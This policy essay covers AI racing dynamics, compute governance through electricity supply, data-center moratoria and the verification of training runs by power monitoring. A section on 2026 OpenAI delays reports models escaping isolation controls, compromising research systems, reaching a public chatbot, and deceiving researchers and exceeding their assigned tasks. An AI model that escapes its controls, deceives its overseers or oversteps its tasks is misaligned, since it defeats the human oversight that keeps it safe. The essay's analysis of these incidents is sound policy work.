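*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show when competition leads developers to neglect safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. It then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

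A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, so all choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and it has now made that victory more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

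*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

If this exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

With two teams, enmity (*e*) of 1 and a weight on capability (*μ*) of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Halving the two teams' enmity cuts the risk to zero, and so does doubling *μ*, because capability then counts for more and skipping precautions helps a team less.

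Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, *μ* = 2 and enmity *e* = 1, the risk is zero when no team knows any capabilities. It rises to 33% when each team knows only its own, because a weak team cuts safety to compensate. It reaches 42% when every team knows all the capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. But when enmity and *μ* are both low, sharing all the information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. When teams know only their own capability and *μ* is high, adding teams can reduce the risk, because a weak team is less likely to win.

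Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss electricity, so applying their model to it is an inference. In the model, giving every team the same extra capability changes nothing, because only the differences between scores matter. That fits firms A and B, which stayed three months apart. But the model doesn't include time. Its teams can choose any level of safety at once, whereas A and B needed a test that researchers hadn't finished. The model therefore leaves out the main harm of speeding everyone up, which is that researchers have less time to finish such tests.

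A power buildout could still change the model's variables. Faster grid connections might let more companies compete at the frontier, which would usually add to the risk. A shortage may hold back some developers more than others, since it favours companies rich enough to build their own plants. If so, ending it could also bring developers' capabilities closer together, which would lower *μ* and make cutting safety more tempting. Officials may create enmity by justifying new power plants as part of an arms race, as Burgum has. Gigawatt data centers are hard to hide, so rivals can estimate each other's computing power, and that knowledge makes the modelled race more dangerous in most cases.

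These effects work in different directions, and nobody has measured them. The model also assumes one decisive winner, an assumption Graylin rejects. Its teams have no reason for caution except the risk of disaster, whereas real developers also have to sell what they build.

### What delayed OpenAI in 2026

During internal cybersecurity tests in 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. This kind of training rewards a model for good results on practice tasks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company said that stricter security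 had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI soon had to stop again after an AI agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, IANS reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

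On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. In tests the model had reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, citing The Wall Street Journal).

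More electricity would not have fixed the problems behind these delays, but it could make some precautions easier to run. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the AI activity it covered. A developer short of electricity would have to take that computing power from research or customers.

OpenAI's two pauses were also short. Together they lasted less than a month, far less than the six months that A and B gained from faster permits. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Still, it accepted the delays while its competitors kept working. Part of the reason may be commercial, since customers have little use for a model that deceives them and ignores instructions. Mowshowitz had made a similar point about the Action Plan, arguing that developers can't deploy AI they can't rely on, so for now some safety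 work also helps them compete.

In August Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Neither company was stopping, but all the frontier developers signed a joint letter on "pacing" their work. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for developers to act together and for governments to change developers' incentives, so that safety could keep up with capability. Armstrong and colleagues had recommended agreements of this kind in 2013, as a way for teams to escape an equilibrium that no team could safely leave on its own. OpenAI left its specific proposals on pacing for a later paper.

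## Using electricity supply to govern AI

AI developers need so much electricity that governments can use its supply to influence them. A government could help developers get power in exchange for better security, monitor power use to find large training sites, or stop companies from building new ones. These are forms of compute governance, which means steering AI by controlling chips, data centers and the power they use.

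In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued that governments can control compute more easily than data or algorithms. Large amounts of compute are easy to detect and measure, governments can deny people access to it, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Electricity supply is less concentrated, since anyone with gas and a turbine can generate power. But electricity has a different advantage for governments, because smugglers can move chips across a border but not a gigawatt power plant.

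### Conditions on government help

In early 2025, the last part of the Institute for Progress's *Compute in America* series proposed a bargain between the government and AI companies. The government would create Special Compute Zones, where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, about 50 times the size of the largest at the time. The zones would be on federal land, at old coal or nuclear sites, or in places suited to geothermal power.

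The government would speed up permits and help finance new kinds of power plants. It would also use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense, to give AI data centers priority for turbines and transformers. In return, companies would have to protect their models against hackers working for foreign states. They would follow the strictest federal standards for defense contractors and cloud services, and intelligence agencies would help them screen staff and test their defenses.

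IFP argued that companies won't adopt strong security by themselves because they are racing each other. Strong security is expensive and slows research, so a company that adopts it when its rivals don't may fall behind. But the public would bear much of the harm if China stole a powerful model. IFP calls this a market failure, meaning that companies acting in their own interest spend less on security than the country needs.

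The bargain could help in the earlier example, where firm A is three months ahead of firm B. If strong security delayed A by four months, A would lose its lead by adopting it alone. But if a zone also gave A power six months sooner, A would finish two months earlier than planned. B would then have a good reason to accept the same terms. The incentive has to be faster access to power, not a lower price, because electricity costs these companies little compared with chips.

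The bargain makes safety work harder, because both models now arrive two months sooner and researchers have less time to prepare. It also deals mainly with theft, so a developer could meet every security standard on IFP's list and still train a model that deceives its operators. In its submission for the AI Action Plan, IFP asked the government to evaluate models and fund research on making them reliable, but as separate programs rather than conditions for getting power. IFP also admitted that the existing security standards would not stop the most capable attackers.

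President Joe Biden had already tried a version of this bargain. His order of 14 January 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), told the Defense and Energy Departments to find at least three sites each, if possible, for frontier AI data centers. Companies would compete to lease them, with the aim of running at full capacity by the end of 2027. As far as the law and national security allowed, the leases had to require companies to:

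- buy enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour;
- follow federal standards for protecting the site and the models' weights;
- sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to help it evaluate models for national-security and other significant risks;
- report their investors, and limit the role of any that the departments considered a security risk;
- pay all the costs of the project, including new power lines.

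This went further than IFP's zones because it gave the government a way to examine the models as well as guard them. But the evaluation term only required developers to cooperate, and it set no level of danger at which they would have to stop training or withhold a model. The conditions also applied only to federal sites, so a company could avoid them by building on private land.

IFP thought the order required too little security and offered too little help. The order had no full plan for faster permits and no solution to the turbine shortage. It also ruled out ordinary gas plants, which IFP considered essential in the short term, by counting gas as clean only if the plant captured at least 90% of its carbon dioxide. Conditions unrelated to AI risk make the offer less attractive, which leaves the government with less to trade for security and evaluations.

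The departments had until 30 June 2025 to write the lease terms. Trump revoked the order on 23 July, according to the US Code notes reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. His permitting order of the same day set no comparable conditions. The White House text says data centers on federal land must be consistent with the land's intended purpose, but it doesn't require companies to protect model weights, submit to evaluations or buy clean power.

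Some of the Biden conditions survive in weaker forms. Companies that sign the voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge commit to paying for their own power. The AI Action Plan gave the AI Safety Institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a role in evaluating frontier models, but didn't make evaluation a condition for getting land or electricity.

States can set conditions too. Pennsylvania now requires data center developers to pay for their own energy infrastructure, meet environmental standards and get local consent before it issues permits, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). A state could add security or safety conditions, although few state permitting offices could judge whether a developer had met them.

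### What power use can reveal

Large training sites are hard to hide. They take a year or more to build, need substations and cooling equipment, and give off a lot of heat. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of the largest sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. Utilities know much more, because they have to plan for a large customer years ahead and meter its use.

Utilities lack some of this information when a site generates its own power, but the power plant can be detected in other ways. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, took thermal images of xAI's site in Memphis and found 33 gas turbines giving off heat, though the company had applied for permits for only 15. If a local group could detect them from the air, a foreign government with spy satellites could too.

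Power data can therefore show roughly how large a site is and when it starts running, and put an upper bound on how much training it could have done. At the efficiency of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B run, a 1-gigawatt site could do about 1.5e27 FLOP in the time that run took. With the better chips and 8-bit numbers that Epoch AI expected by 2030, it could do eight times as much, so an estimate based only on power draw could be far off. A site may also run below capacity, and outsiders can misjudge even a well-documented American site, as Epoch AI first did with Abilene.

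The biggest gap is that a power meter can't show what the chips are computing. The same gigawatt could train a new model, answer customers' questions or run a weather simulation. Detailed readings offer some clues. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models, thousands of chips paused and restarted together, and the site's power draw swung by tens of megawatts. Chips answering separate questions are less likely to do this. But an operator can smooth out the swings with batteries or by giving idle chips pointless work, so these readings would more easily catch violators who don't try to hide their training.

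This matters for international agreements to limit AI, because each country would want to know whether the others were complying. In November 2025, a draft agreement was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to cause human extinction. The draft would ban training runs above 1e24 FLOP, a fortieth of the computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Countries would have to register and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips.

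Sixteen H100s draw about 27 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, about as much as 23 average American homes. No satellite or utility could reliably pick out a cluster that small. The draft therefore depends mainly on tracking chips from the factory, gathering them in declared sites and inspecting those sites.

Power data are much more useful for an agreement that limits only the largest runs. They could reveal an undeclared gigawatt campus or show that a site was still running after its owner promised to close it. Inspectors or monitoring equipment on the chips would still have to determine what a declared site was doing.

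### Moratoria on new data centers

In 2026 a growing number of politicians tried to stop data center construction altogether. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) on 25 March and announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The bill would stop developers from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress enacts a broad AI law that expressly ends the ban, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

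AI risk is one of the bill's main motives. Sanders called AI "literally an existential threat to the existence of the human race", as quoted in NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, said the bill would slow AI down "to give democracy a chance to catch up". The moratorium would end once safeguards were in place, including ones to ensure that AI is safe, as well as to protect workers, electricity prices and the environment.

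The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. The Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, carried by PBS, 2026). Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, later also called for a national moratorium, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*.

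State politicians have gone further, mostly for other reasons. On 14 July New York became the first state to impose a moratorium. Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for up to a year for new data centers that need more than 50 megawatts, while large projects in the state were seeking more than 12 gigawatts of grid connections (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). She cited utility bills, water and noise (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). By 2 December a bill with stricter rules was on its way to her (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*).

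Texas has been far more welcoming to energy projects, but its governor, Greg Abbott, also halted data center approvals in August until regulators had audited every data center that wanted to join the state's grid (Cobler and Martinez, 2026, *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed*). In September he extended the pause to environmental permits as part of an effort to slow construction before the November election (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). Regulators were reviewing those permits again by 18 November, two weeks after the election (Scripps News, 2026, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*).

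Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, asked her state's environmental regulator to pause permits, which DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* described as a de facto moratorium. Other governors have blocked moratoriums. Maine's legislature voted to freeze permits for data centers over 20 megawatts until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill. She said she would have signed it if it had exempted a project at a former paper mill, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud More Moratoriums on Data Centers*. Vermont's governor also vetoed a moratorium, ION Analytics (2026) reported.

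Most of the restrictions in force are local. In Monterey Park, California, 88% of voters approved a permanent ban. By October there were more than 300 local moratoria, but SemiAnalysis checked projects one by one and found that the moratoria would probably delay only three, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Those three total about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in the affected areas. For comparison, SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027. Most of the other projects were unaffected because the moratorium didn't cover their site, came after they had their permits, or would end before they needed one. The analysis left out the Texas permit pause.

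People worried about AI risk disagree about whether to support moratoria on construction. Supporters argue that a ban is simple and that voters who don't care about superintelligence may back it anyway. They also argue that it would slow the growth of training runs and give Congress a reason to pass safety laws. MIRI also wants to halt frontier development, but its draft agreement would do so internationally, led by the United States and China, so that neither had to stop alone.

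Mowshowitz takes the risk of extinction as seriously as Sanders does, yet he wanted the Action Plan to add more electric power. Aschenbrenner's case for keeping clusters in America is also an argument against a national moratorium. A construction ban also doesn't make existing models safer. If Congress had passed the Sanders bill in March 2026, OpenAI's models would probably still have escaped their controls that summer, because the company already had the data centers it needed to train and test them.

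The state and local moratoria are even less useful for safety, because they respond to complaints about electricity bills and water use. A company can address those complaints by building its own power plant and recycling its cooling water. New York could then lift its moratorium without learning anything about the models the company trains.

### Moving abroad, better methods and sudden jumps

Developers might respond to any strict limit by building abroad, perhaps in the Gulf states that worried Aschenbrenner. IFP warned that those states were also offering government money for construction. The Sanders bill tries to prevent this by restricting exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar protections, according to Converge Digest's *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill Seeking Moratorium on AI Data Centers*. That could work while developers need American-designed chips, but a power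 limit would then depend heavily on the chip controls. Without those controls, it might move the largest clusters to places where the United States is less able to inspect or protect them.

Better chips and methods would also weaken a limit on power. Suppose a government froze the power of the largest training cluster but let its owner replace the chips. At recent rates, each year more efficient chips would multiply the cluster's compute by 1.4, and better methods would triple the effectiveness of that compute. If training runs stayed the same length, the cluster's effective compute would therefore grow 4.2-fold a year. Without the freeze, compute itself would grow about fourfold a year, and effective compute about 12-fold.

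After two years, effective compute would be about 18 times its starting level with the freeze and 144 times without it. On this rough measure, the frozen cluster would take about three and a half years to reach 144 times, a delay of about a year and a half. The delay could be longer if the freeze also left researchers with less power for the experiments that produce better methods.

An extra year and a half could be very useful for safety research, but some of that time might be lost when the limit ended. In this example, the unrestricted cluster would be eight times as powerful as the frozen one after two years. If developers had spent those years stockpiling chips and preparing sites, they could close much of that gap at once, and models might then improve faster than safety researchers or regulators could handle.

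The danger depends on what the government restricts. After a ban on construction ended, developers would still have to build the data centers, which Anthropic estimates takes up to two years. A limit on how much power finished data centers can use would be much riskier to lift, because the chips would already be in place. The government could reduce the risk by raising the limit in stages.

### What plentiful power would change

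The federal effort to remove power limits weakens the government's position in a bargain like IFP's. If every developer gets power six months sooner without conditions, firm A has no reason to accept a four-month security delay to get it. The government would need to offer something developers still lacked. At the end of 2026 that might be large gas turbines, which have a six-year wait. The president could still use the Defense Production Act to decide who got them first.

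Faster building produces more gigawatt campuses, which are easy to see from space. But shorter environmental reviews may leave fewer public documents about a site, and off-grid plants leave fewer utility records. IFP suggested classifying some environmental reviews to make it harder for opponents to sue. The US government would still have the information, but researchers, local residents and other countries would have less of it. Splitting a training run among many sites would also make the run's total size harder to judge.

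The buildout makes moratoria harder to impose and less effective. Developers on federal land may be able to avoid local zoning, and IFP argued that the Defense Production Act might let the government override state and local restrictions elsewhere. The Council and the White House are also trying to address the complaints about electricity bills that built support for many moratoria. A later ban on construction wouldn't affect data centers that had already been built. After several more years of building, a government that wanted to slow AI would have to make companies switch off chips they had already paid for, which would be far more expensive and politically difficult than refusing a permit.
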